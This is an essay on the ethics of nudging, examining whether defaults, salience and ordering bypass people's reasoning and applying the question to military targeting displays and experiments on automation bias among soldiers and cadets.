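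Andreas Schmidt's defence, also from 2019, avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on what a mechanism is for. As Douglas reports it, Schmidt holds that a way of deciding is rational in an environment to the extent that it reliably achieves the person's ends there, given her psychology. On this *ecological* conception of rationality, keeping the default is a rational habit for an employee whose employer chooses defaults carefully, but the same habit is a poor one for somebody buying from a website that preselects the most expensive delivery.

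Douglas uses Schmidt's argument to separate two complaints that critics often conflate. One is that a nudge *harnesses irrationality*, meaning it works through an irrational process. The other is that it *subverts rationality*, meaning it leaves the person reasoning less well than she otherwise would have. A nudge could do the first without the second. If a shopper was always going to grab whatever was nearest, moving the apples closer harnesses that habit but doesn't make her any less rational. Schmidt thinks many nudges do neither, and that some make people more rational by arranging the environment so that their habits serve them better.

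Bart Engelen argues that removing a nudge does not restore people's rationality, because other features of the situation will influence them instead. As Schmidt and Engelen later summarise his view, respecting people as agents does not mean treating them as perfectly rational choosers. In their survey, they also question whether nudges work only through automatic thinking. Seat-belt alarms and coloured labels showing a product's sugar content catch people's attention automatically, but direct it to something they can then think about. Hansen and Jespersen classify such nudges separately from those that rely mainly on automatic responses.

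Schmidt's standard is about success, which can depend on things outside the person. If a good employer replaces a careless one, an employee who always keeps the default becomes more rational by this standard, even if her thinking stays the same. That will not satisfy someone who, like Enoch, cares about why a choice fits a person's commitments.

### Reasoning well with a rule of thumb

Parmer thinks that nudges work through people's dispositions to decide by particular rules of thumb, and he distinguishes three things that the word "nudging" tends to blur. A *nudge* is a feature of the situation that enables such a disposition by making it possible to use the rule. A person is *nudged* when the situation enables the disposition and something then triggers it. She performs a *nudged action* when the disposition leads to a decision and she acts on it.

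Suppose three new employees receive a pension form with a savings rate already ticked, and all three tend to follow the rule of doing nothing when they don't know enough to make an informed choice. The tick is a nudge for each of them because it makes doing nothing an option. Anna has studied the plans and feels able to decide, so nothing triggers the rule and she is not nudged. Ben finds the form baffling, which triggers the rule, and he leaves the tick where it is. Carla is just as baffled, but she calls her sister, an accountant, and picks another rate. She was nudged but did not perform the nudged action. Ben's and Carla's own judgement that they don't know enough is the immediate trigger, not the tick.

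On this account, nudged people do reason, though not very elaborately. A critic could still object that they reason badly. Parmer thinks this would matter because a person guides her own actions only to the extent that she reasons well. To reason well while nudged, he says, she must use a good rule and be flexible about using it.

He does not accept that a good rule must take account of everything relevant. People have limited time and memory, and a rule they can't follow is useless to them. Simple rules can also do surprisingly well. One such rule is to count the features in an option's favour and subtract the number against it, without weighting them by importance. In some conditions this predicts an option's quality better than multiple regression, which estimates a separate weight for each feature. The simple count performs better relative to regression as the number of features grows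 and as they become more closely correlated.

But Parmer also thinks that a rule may be a bad one for a person if it has no connection with what that person regards as a reason. If the order of names on a ballot matched the candidates' quality, for some reason unknown to voters, then voters who always chose the first name would choose well. Parmer says that "choose the first name" would still not be a good rule for them to reason with. Schmidt's standard seems to count it as a good rule, because it would reliably get these voters what they want. He might answer that the rule would also have to keep working if circumstances changed a little, but a stable match between order and quality would meet that demand. The two defences therefore disagree about nudges that work well for reasons the chooser can't see.

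Flexibility means being ready to drop a rule, even a good one such as believing experts. Parmer imagines a tobacco expert, Dr. Smog, who says on television that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. A sensible viewer who suspects that a cigarette manufacturer pays Smog's salary will not believe him.

The same can happen in Parmer's canteen, where a "Wellness Guru" has put fruit at the entrance. A diner who usually takes the first acceptable item may have two kinds of reason not to. She may think the best dish is so much better that it is worth walking to the far end. Or she may suspect that the Guru arranged the food for profit, in which case coming first no longer counts in an item's favour.

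Parmer admits that this part of his defence depends on whether people who see a reason to drop a rule actually drop it, which nobody had directly tested as far as he knew in 2022. If they don't, the claim that nudges undermine self-guidance becomes much stronger. He also warns that a designer can exploit people who reason well, so a nudge that meets his conditions can still be harmful.

### Can people easily resist?

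Saghai (2013) defends nudging without claiming that nudges give reasons. He accepts that they influence people without engaging their capacity to deliberate, and asks whether they can still preserve freedom of choice in a robust sense. He defines nudging as making another person more likely to do something, mainly by triggering "shallow cognitive processes" (roughly the automatic ones of dual-process theory), while leaving their options intact and not substantially controlling them.

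The condition about control is the most important part of the reply to the critics. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a commentary on Saghai's paper, quotes his test, which is that the person "could easily not" do the thing if she did not want to. It adds that we have to judge this from her perspective, not the designer's.

Saghai sets three requirements for this ability. The person must have the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her and the capacity to inhibit the inclination that the nudge triggers, and nothing in her circumstances may seriously interfere with her using either capacity more or less effortlessly. A worker who could normally notice that a default is steering her and untick it may fail the third requirement if her manager gives her only ten seconds to sign.

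This gives "nudge" a narrower meaning than it has in Thaler and Sunstein's book. *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, another commentary, observes that fewer policies would then count as nudges, but those that did would be less troublesome. The gain is partly verbal, because a default that most people can't easily refuse is no less objectionable when we stop calling it a nudge. Schmidt and Engelen sensibly point out that we have reason to keep such influences easy to resist whatever we call them. They add that supporters of nudging face an awkward consequence, because a nudge has to change what people do to be worthwhile, but the better it works, the more we may wonder whether people can resist it.

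Saghai's emphasis on shallow processing may also be too simple. Psychologists sometimes explain nudges by describing people as "cognitive misers" who avoid mental effort. The Psychonomic Society's *You should read this article* describes work by Aba Szollosi, Nathan Wang-Ly and Ben Newell, who doubt that this metaphor captures the range of ways people decide. If they are right, quite a few nudges may not work mainly through shallow processes, and so would fall outside Saghai's definition.

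De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, raise a more precise objection to his requirement that people be able to notice the pressure. They argue that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent, whereas many writers reason that nobody can easily resist an influence she can't detect. They separate what someone might know about a nudge into facts about the environment (the crisps are at eye level), facts about its effect (eye-level food sells better) and facts about the nudger (the boss put the crisps there to sell more of them).

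In De Marco and Douglas's main example, Giovanni, a chief executive, secretly has unhealthy snacks put at eye level in the company canteen because he wants his staff to buy them. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years to keep his athletic figure, looks for something healthier and buys it. He doesn't know that eye-level placement influences what people buy, or that Giovanni planned it, and he may have no easy way to find out. De Marco and Douglas think Jacob has still easily resisted the nudge.

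One might object that Jacob felt no temptation and so had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, a dieting colleague whom the display does tempt. She reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves the snacks alone, although she knows as little about Giovanni as Jacob does. One might also object that neither of them resists *the nudge*, because neither intends to defy it. They reply that if resistance required this intention, it would stop mattering morally. Suppose a canteen nudges people towards healthy food without their knowing. A diner who barely feels the pull deliberates normally and takes the cake she would have taken anyway. It is hard to believe the canteen has seriously wronged her just because she didn't know there was anything to defy.

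De Marco and Douglas argue that a person resists a nudge if they encounter it and intentionally do something contrary to it. Telling people about a nudge can even make it harder to resist. If an employer explains that it chose a default to increase pension savings, employees may take this as good advice and be less willing to opt out. De Marco and Douglas accept that transparency may still matter for other reasons, such as holding nudgers to account.

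Their argument against the awareness condition is convincing for cases like these, where Jacob and Liliana can tell which snacks are unhealthy by looking at them and so don't need to know about the nudge. If the packets were blank, Jacob could still reach past the ones at eye level, but he wouldn't know when he should. The officer in the invented case is closer to this position, since nothing on her screen shows which targets nobody may attack. A person may be able to resist an influence easily if she wants to, yet lack the facts that would make her want to.

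### Do people recognise a recommendation?

Levy says that nudges give reasons because people take them as recommendations. Douglas replies that taking something as a recommendation is not the same as recognising one. He imagines a person who, whenever she finds a receipt on the ground, assumes that somebody dropped it to recommend the shop. Occasionally she is right, but she still does not recognise the recommendation, because she would have assumed there was one anyway.

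For the same reason, a diner who takes the food at eye level recognises a recommendation only if she is sensitive to whether anybody is making one. Staff might instead have arranged the shelves to save time when restocking, and Douglas doubts that diners can tell the difference. In a food placement study he cites, only 3 of 91 people correctly identified the nudge afterwards, and the nudge worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed their motives.

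The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks. If people already assume that a shop puts food at eye level because it recommends it, they learn nothing new from a notice confirming this, so we would expect it to make no difference. A more revealing test would be to tell them that the food was arranged at random. If they still favoured the food at eye level, it would be hard to argue that they were following a recommendation.

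Douglas suggests that Levy could also argue that a nudge gives reasons because people respond to it only when they have the reason in question. For example, a prominent salad might prompt diners to think about what they should eat, and those with no reason to eat salad might ignore it. Douglas calls this rational filtering. He knows of no evidence that nudged people typically filter in this way, but he thinks it is the most promising thing for a defender of nudges to look for.

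But he argues that this would prove too much. Suppose that prisoners drink too little because their canteen is cold, and the staff openly spray the air with a hormone that makes people thirsty. The body produces the same hormone when it needs water, so the spray works through a process that normally serves people's ends, and Schmidt's defence applies to it. Suppose the spray also has more effect on dehydrated prisoners, who have more reason to drink. On the best version of Levy's account, the staff are then giving them a reason. Yet it seems odd to say that spraying prisoners with hormones treats them as rational agents.

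Defenders can explain how the spray differs from a nudge, or they can accept that it does treat the prisoners as rational. The second answer is more plausible than it sounds, because our discomfort may come largely from other wrongs. Douglas notes, for instance, that the spray may infringe the prisoners' right to control what happens to their bodies. Even so, the example is a problem for anyone who thinks an influence respects people whenever it is reliably connected to their reasons.

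In an earlier essay, Levy defended "nudges to reason", which make people more receptive to evidence. Geoff Keeling replies that Levy fails to show that even these nudges, which seem the easiest to defend, respect the autonomy of the people they affect. Levy's defense does leave a gap, because he claims that a process in the person's mind responds to reasons, while Hausman and Welch's complaint is about whether she controls her own deliberation. Her reasoning could respond to reasons without being under her control. For example, if a friend always chooses which evidence a man reads, and chooses well, the man may reason well even though he does not direct his own reasoning.

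### What a nudge must do for these defences to work

None of these defences covers every nudge. Levy and Schmidt both require the cue to *track reasons*, meaning that its presence must correlate with facts that count in favour of the option it promotes. A default that a careful employer sets for her staff passes this test, but a ballot order drawn by lot does not. Whether a cue passes depends on its setting, so it may stop passing when the setting changes, even if it looks the same.

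If Parmer and Douglas are right, tracking is not enough. The person's response also has to depend on the tracking, so that she would give the cue less weight if she had grounds to think it no longer tracked anything. Parmer would add that the rule she follows should appeal to something she herself counts as a reason. "This is what the pension experts suggest" would meet this condition, but "this came first" would not.

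She must also be able to go against the cue without much effort. She needs access to the facts about the options that would give her a reason to refuse, because without them she can refuse only at random or on principle. She does not need to know that anyone is nudging her.

The officer with the 60 objects can reject a target easily, and a perfect ranking would track the reasons for choosing one target over another. But her approval doesn't depend on the ranking doing so, since she would confirm targets from the worst ranking just as readily. Schmidt could still call her way of deciding rational as long as the ranking stayed good. Parmer could not, unless the officer had grounds for trusting the ranking and would stop relying on it if she lost those grounds. An experimenter could test whether she would stop by keeping the layout the same, changing the ranking so that it no longer reflected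 the targets' merits, and giving her some evidence of the change.

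## Do defaults, salience and ordering affect judgement in the same way?

The screen in the invented case combines a preselected answer with a ranking, and a real one would probably add coloured boxes and scores. Philosophers tend to discuss these devices together as nudges, but whether a nudge bypasses a person's reason depends on why it works. Defaults, salience and ordering may work for different reasons. Psychologists have more than one explanation for each, and several can be true at once.

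### Defaults

Inertia is the simplest explanation of why defaults work. Changing a default takes effort, even if it is only a phone call, and people put it off. An employee may decide to save more and still be saving at the default rate five years later. The default bypasses her reason fairly clearly, because her judgement has no effect on what she does. Some inertia is sensible, though. Someone choosing between two nearly identical plans may think that the slightly better one is not worth an hour of her time.

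Another explanation is loss aversion. People usually dislike losses more than they enjoy gains, and a default can make an option feel like something they already have. Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi designed a savings plan around this aversion, described in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004). Employees dislike seeing their take-home pay fall, so the plan asked them to commit part of their future pay rises. At the first company to try it, an adviser offered the plan to employees who had refused to save much more immediately. Of these, 78 per cent joined, and over 40 months the joiners' average savings rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay. However, employees were not randomly assigned to the plan, and inertia probably contributed, since members stayed in it unless they asked to leave.

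A person who keeps a default out of loss aversion does weigh the options, but the weight she gives each one depends on which option somebody else preselected. Hausman and Welch would have good grounds for calling this a loss of control over her own evaluations, and it at least partly bypasses her rational agency.

The remaining explanation is that people take the default as advice. The psychologists Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested this in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), using questions about organ donation and retirement saving. Participants who imagined setting a policy tended to choose the default that matched their own view of what people should do. Other participants, who learned only which default a policymaker had set, tended to infer what the policymaker favoured. So a default can carry information about the person who set it, and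 Levy relies on this finding when he argues that nudges give reasons. If people keep the default because of that information, the default does not bypass their rational agency. But an employee might correctly infer that her employer recommends a plan and still keep it only because the form for changing it is a nuisance.

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, who pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, so if half of people would choose an option without a default, roughly three quarters would choose it with one. Results varied a great deal, and in two of the studies the default put people off. Defaults worked better when people saw them as the designer's recommendation, and when they reflected the status quo. This gives some support to the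 recommendation and loss-aversion explanations, but it is not conclusive because the studies differed in many other ways.

### Approval by exception

A stronger default than a ticked "approve" box is approval by exception, in which a proposal goes ahead unless somebody objects.

Approval by exception, in which silence counts as consent, appears in slides on Britain's Digital Targeting Web, released in November 2026. The Digital Targeting Web is a programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. According to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, the government promised more than a billion pounds for it and committed to a basic working version in 2026. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, says it is not an independent system or project, because it will depend on existing military infrastructure and concepts. Slides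 are weak evidence of how any unit will work. The effect of the default also depends on the stage at which silence counts as consent. If silence only moves a nomination to the next stage, where another officer must order the strike, the default affects what that officer sees, but if silence releases the weapon, the default decides whether people die.

All three explanations could apply to the officer who is supposed to object. Inertia matters more when she has less time, and speed is one of the programme's main aims. RUSI quotes officials who want British forces to act "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030, and the UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) has a heading about making decisions faster. Loss aversion could matter too, because once staff have assigned an aircraft to a target, stopping the strike may feel like giving the target up.

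The officer might also treat the default as a recommendation, but whoever introduced approval by exception chose it for every future nomination before seeing any of them. An employer who picks a default pension plan, by contrast, has presumably looked at that plan. At most, the officer can infer that whoever set the default trusts the process in general. In the invented case, "approve" is preselected on all 20 rows, so the tick cannot help her distinguish the lawful targets from the others. Such a default does not track reasons for striking one target over another, even when she sincerely reads it as advice.

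### Salience

People cannot attend to everything at once, so they notice a highlighted fact sooner and think about it longer. In *Manipulation, Salience, and Nudges* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle says he thinks that manipulating someone means trying to get her to make a mistake, such as believing something false or paying attention to the wrong things. But people also neglect things that matter. So a nudger manipulates someone if he makes a trivial fact stand out so that she will give it too much weight, but not if he makes a neglected fact stand out and she then gives it about the weight it deserves.

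In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft report an experiment that fits the benign case. American price tags usually leave out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. For three weeks a Californian grocery shop added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 products. Sales of those products fell by about 8 per cent compared with similar products and nearby shops. A survey found that customers generally already knew which goods were taxed. They had been giving too little weight to something they knew, and the tags corrected this.

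This case is easy because a dollar of tax costs the same as any other dollar, so there is a correct weight for the tax. Parmer describes a harder one. A surgeon thinks her patient will worry too much about a feeding tube and a painful recovery, and will refuse an operation that could greatly improve his life. She can tell him that four in five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five still has it after surgery. She will tell him about the tube either way. By Noggle's standard, whether she may stress the four in five depends on whether the patient really was going to give the tube too much weight. That depends partly on what he cares about, which she may misjudge.

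She also cannot avoid the problem by sticking to the facts, since she has to choose some wording. Lichtenberg (2016) makes this point in *For Your Own Good* with an experiment in remote Ethiopian villages. Researchers showed some villagers documentaries about people from the same region who had escaped poverty by setting goals and working hard. Others watched an entertainment video, and a third group only answered a survey. Six months later, the documentaries had raised people's aspirations and had small positive effects on saving, borrowing and children's schooling. The films were true, but the researchers could have chosen equally true films about people who had tried and failed. Lichtenberg concludes that the line between informing and nudging is hard to draw. Noggle's standard still helps somewhat, because we can ask whether the villagers had been underestimating their chances. If they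 had, the films improved their judgement despite being one-sided.

Salience therefore bypasses reason when the attention it attracts leads a person to give a fact the wrong weight, or when she chooses the highlighted option just because it caught her eye. Attracting attention automatically is not enough. People may also take emphasis as a sign that somebody thinks a fact is important, much as they take a default as advice.

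On a targeting display, the obvious counterpart to a salience nudge is a highlighted candidate. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter relaying reporting by The Intercept, describes a 2019 strike at Barisha. Maven picked out a vehicle there that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground then asked for a strike. Maven gave him information he did not have, and he may have been right to value it. But a flag draws attention to a vehicle's presence, and a commander also needs to know who is inside. If the flag makes him more confident about that, he is treating the vehicle's presence as evidence of who is in it.

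Sometimes the user decides what stands out. Palantir also sells a program called MetaConstellation, which, the company claims, can alert users when conditions they have set are met. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one example of military decision support. An officer who sets her own alerts resembles Bovens's dieter, who put the carrots at the front of his fridge. Because she chose what would catch her eye, she is in a better position to judge what an alert means. An alert may still draw her attention away from facts for which she set none.

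Wood and colleagues also list the worry that decision-support software worsens a bias towards action, the tendency to act when waiting might be wiser. Emphasis could contribute to this. If the display marks every possible target and nothing that counts against attacking it, the reasons to strike will be easier to see than the reasons to wait. Maven's reported blue no-strike boxes make reasons not to strike easier to see.

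The confidence score is a more complicated kind of emphasis because it combines many facts into one prominent number. Human Rights Watch has described how the Israeli system Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to armed groups. According to *Când ajunge inteligența artificială să decidă cine moare*, an analysis in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, these scores often came from patterns in surveillance data. Knowing certain people or changing phones frequently could raise someone's score.

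Such a score can help an officer who would otherwise ignore half the evidence. It can also encourage the rule of thumb psychologists call "take the best", which Parmer mentions among those a nudge might act on. Someone using this rule ranks the features of the options by importance and decides by the most important one that distinguishes them. This often works well, for instance when choosing a car. But if a score is the largest thing on the screen, an officer may treat it as the most important feature because of its size and never consider the others.

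The officer may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the screen shows a man's score of 90 and, underneath, a note that he often phones two suspected fighters. If the program used those calls to work out the score, the note adds no new evidence, but it looks like independent confirmation. The officer is reasoning, and nobody has hidden the facts from her, but the layout still leads her to give the calls more weight than they deserve.

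### Ordering

When people choose the first option on a list, they may be *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. They may also pay less attention as they go down, assume that whoever made the list put the best options at the top, or not care which option they choose.

A satisficer responds to reasons up to a point. A diner who takes the first acceptable dish has judged it acceptable, and she would have passed over a bad one. But the order determines which of the acceptable dishes she gets, and she never compares them. This bypasses her rational agency only partly, if at all, and is often reasonable because it saves her time.

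Ballots provide the best evidence that order alone can change choices. California officials draw a random alphabet to order the names, then rotate the order across electoral districts, so the same candidate is first in some places and further down in others. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008), by Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai, used this lottery to study elections from 1978 to 2002. Order mattered most where voters had the least other information to go on. Being first had little effect on major-party candidates in general elections, but it gained them one to three percentage points in primaries, where voters choose within a party. In nonpartisan contests, whose ballots show no party beside the names, the gain was about three points.

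Australia requires its citizens to vote and to number every candidate in order of preference. Some voters number the candidates from top to bottom, which Australians call the "donkey vote". Levy cites an estimate that donkey votes make up 0.7 per cent of all votes, which is enough to decide some seats.

Levy notes that donkey voters, who number the candidates in the order listed, may have different motives. Some find it easy and don't care who wins, while others are protesting against compulsory voting. If a voter has made no judgement about the candidates, the order has not bypassed one. Other people number from the top because reading a name first makes them think better of that candidate, so the order has affected their judgement without giving them a reason. A third kind of voter may choose their first few preferences carefully and number the rest in the order listed. All three can hand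 in the same ballot paper, so the totals measure how much order matters but not how often it bypasses anyone's reason.

Order can also influence people who are thinking hard. Lichtenberg retells a story by the lawyer William Simon, whose client, Mrs. Jones, had to decide whether to accept a plea deal over a minor traffic accident. Simon explained the advantages of the deal first and the disadvantages second, and ended by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then went over the same considerations, but he put the disadvantages of a trial last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail and left out the remark about justice. She accepted. The story does not isolate the effect of order, since the colleague also changed the emphasis and may have had more authority. But Mrs. Jones was thinking carefully about a serious matter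 with two lawyers and her minister, and the arrangement of the facts still seems to have made a difference.

The test that would help with the officer would keep the layout the same and make the ranking worse. An experiment with search results comes close. Bing Pan and colleagues' *In Google We Trust* (2007) tracked the eyes of college students as they looked for answers with Google, and secretly reversed the order of the results for some of them. The students strongly preferred links near the top, even when the descriptions were less relevant. Those given the worse rankings looked at the results more carefully, so they were not following position blindly, but they still found the right answer less often. Officers might do better, because the students had no warning that the order had been changed and little depended on their answers. The result suggests, though, that noticing a problem with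 a ranking may not be enough to correct for it.

The military counterpart is the ranked list of targets. Suppose the officer in the invented case has five aircraft and works down the list until she has found five acceptable targets. How safe this satisficing is depends on how well she can recognise a lawful target. If she can recognise one, the order affects only which lawful targets she chooses, though she may miss a more important one on row 12. But her screen does not show which targets are lawful, so she will approve the first five rows, and under the worst ranking all five are unlawful.

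Unlike a default that is the same on every row, a ranking can reflect differences between targets. That makes it a more plausible source of reasons, but also more dangerous to follow when it is wrong.

### How large are the effects?

*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, collected more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants in total. The corrected average effect was about 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had larger effects than information or reminders.

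But Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Journals prefer positive results, so trials in which a nudge had no effect often go unpublished, and the average of the published studies comes out too high. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, published later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data using several statistical models that estimate what the missing studies would have added. Their adjusted average effect was 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

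Maier and colleagues found that the effects varied a good deal between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. Their analysis is a good reason to distrust the figure of 0.43, and probably to lower the estimate for defaults as well, but it doesn't establish that defaults have no effect.

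Looking at every trial an organisation has run avoids the problem of missing studies. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) does this for two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government bodies, using records of 126 trials with 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a group of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. The governments mostly changed letters and emails, and seldom changed defaults. Parmer notes that a 2011 House of Lords inquiry found little evidence that measures of this kind work on whole populations, although some had worked in short controlled experiments.

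The governments' figure of 1.4 points is the most trustworthy for ordinary reminders and redesigned letters. Defaults probably have a larger effect. All these estimates come from choices about things like saving, food, health and energy, and an officer reviewing targets has different training and motives and much more at stake. Even if everybody agreed on the average, we could not use it to work out how strongly a targeting display affects her.

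If a layout had a small effect, raising approvals by 1.4 percentage points, a headquarters reviewing 2,000 candidates would approve 28 more of them. Nobody could identify those 28 afterwards, because each officer would have looked at the screen and pressed the button herself. An officer who is sure about a target will decide the same way whatever the layout, just as most Californians voted for their party wherever its candidate was listed on the ballot. A slight influence matters when an officer is nearly undecided, so the extra strikes would probably fall mostly on the targets she had most reason to doubt.

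## Do soldiers accept what the machine recommends, and can they easily refuse?

An officer reviewing targets may not behave like a shopper or a voter, and researchers have recently begun running experiments on soldiers. Most of this work is about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Someone with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a danger because the machine raised no alert. The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

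People who write about military software mostly worry about automation bias, but aversion to automation can also kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgement.

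### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve possible strikes. Some received information from the software and others from human intelligence officers, and some strikes would do much more harm to civilians than others.

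Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to suffer. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he calls the work "a single study with clear limitations".

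These results fit Levy's idea that people treat a recommendation like advice from another person. Participants gave it more or less weight depending on its source, and they seem to have wanted better evidence when a mistake would kill more people. Whether they were right to discount the software depends on how accurate it was compared with the human officers.

The absence of automation bias also does not establish that people check the software's targets properly. Suppose, to invent some figures, that participants approved 80 per cent of the strikes that human officers proposed and 70 per cent of those that the software proposed, but only half from each source deserved approval. The participants would show algorithm aversion while still approving far too many of the software's targets. Comparing the two approval rates shows only which source people trust more.

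It is also unclear why the extra detail closed the gap. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the paper's abstract, which credits the explanations with "more thoughtful evaluations" of what the software recommended. That may be right, but detail can also make a weak claim more convincing. Knowing whether participants approved fewer strikes when the details were unfavourable would help tell these two effects apart.

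According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is accurate, some approvals depended on feelings that had no bearing on the target. Such feelings can influence a decision without any screen layout, so removing the software would not make officers purely rational.

The researchers' University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the method as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Participants knew that nobody would die and that researchers would look at their answers, and either fact could have made them more or less careful.

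### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues studied what happens when the advice is wrong. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to an experiment, and 236 finished it. They compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After some practice, each did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features obscured. They gave their own answer first. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random, and described the adviser as either thoroughly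 tested or still in testing.

The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of recommendations and the comparison group after 23 per cent. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to the cadets, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been thoroughly tested. The comparison group showed no significant difference of this kind.

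The cadets relied on advice more when they had reason to, which looks like the flexibility that Parmer asks of people who follow a rule of thumb. But here the reason was false, because the "thoroughly tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Someone who wanted officers to accept more of a program's recommendations could exploit this sensible habit by describing the program in reassuring terms.

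The best measure of automation bias comes from the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to answer correctly. When the AI's advice was wrong in those rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

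Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds, so if the AI was right in about half of them, the cadets failed to switch in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. But they had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right unaided, so in most of these cases they had probably given the correct answer already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

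They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets did better. This is plausible, but the cadets differed from the comparison group in many other ways, and neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow the wrong advice. Advice that is wrong half the time is also fairly easy to resist. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Soldiers might therefore check good targeting software less closely than poor software, and so be more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

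### Australian trainees and labels on a screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, comes closest to testing what a soldier sees on a display. It describes an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter who was protecting colleagues 500 metres away. An unknown person appeared on the screen and then produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone or a camera. The trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the roughly 20-second clip run to its end.

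Some clips had boxes and labels on the screen like those of a commercial object-recognition program. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, and the remaining clips had none. The labels made no difference to the 54 trainees in the first round, who saw clear footage, so the researchers blurred the footage for another 27 in case people needed the labels more when they couldn't see well.

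The labels still had no statistically significant effect. Trainees decided correctly on 77.6 per cent of the clear clips and 69.4 per cent of the blurred ones. In a questionnaire, those shown blurred footage were more likely to feel that the labels had influenced them. But 27 people are too few to rule out a real effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated probability of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and the researchers could not tell whether this gap was due to chance.

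The object the person was holding mattered much more. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. In the clear footage, trainees had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when he held the camera, so about two in three would have shot a man with a camera. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion elsewhere that the trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. The trainees were also very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

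Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the same 81 people in a shorter article, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw more than the software. The researchers had told them that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Several also found the clips too slow to feel urgent. Dobos and colleagues warn against concluding that such software will have no effect in battle.

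### What the experiments leave untested

The three teams varied who gave a recommendation, whether it was correct, or whether a label appeared. None asked participants to work down a ranked list, highlighted one candidate among several, or preselected an answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the devices that philosophers of nudging discuss.

The Australian labels come closest to a highlight, but a box labelled "rifle" also shows the gunner what the program has detected. And because each clip contained only one unknown person, the box could not draw his attention away from somebody else. If a commander is looking at a map of 40 vehicles with three in yellow boxes, the boxes could draw his attention away from the other 37.

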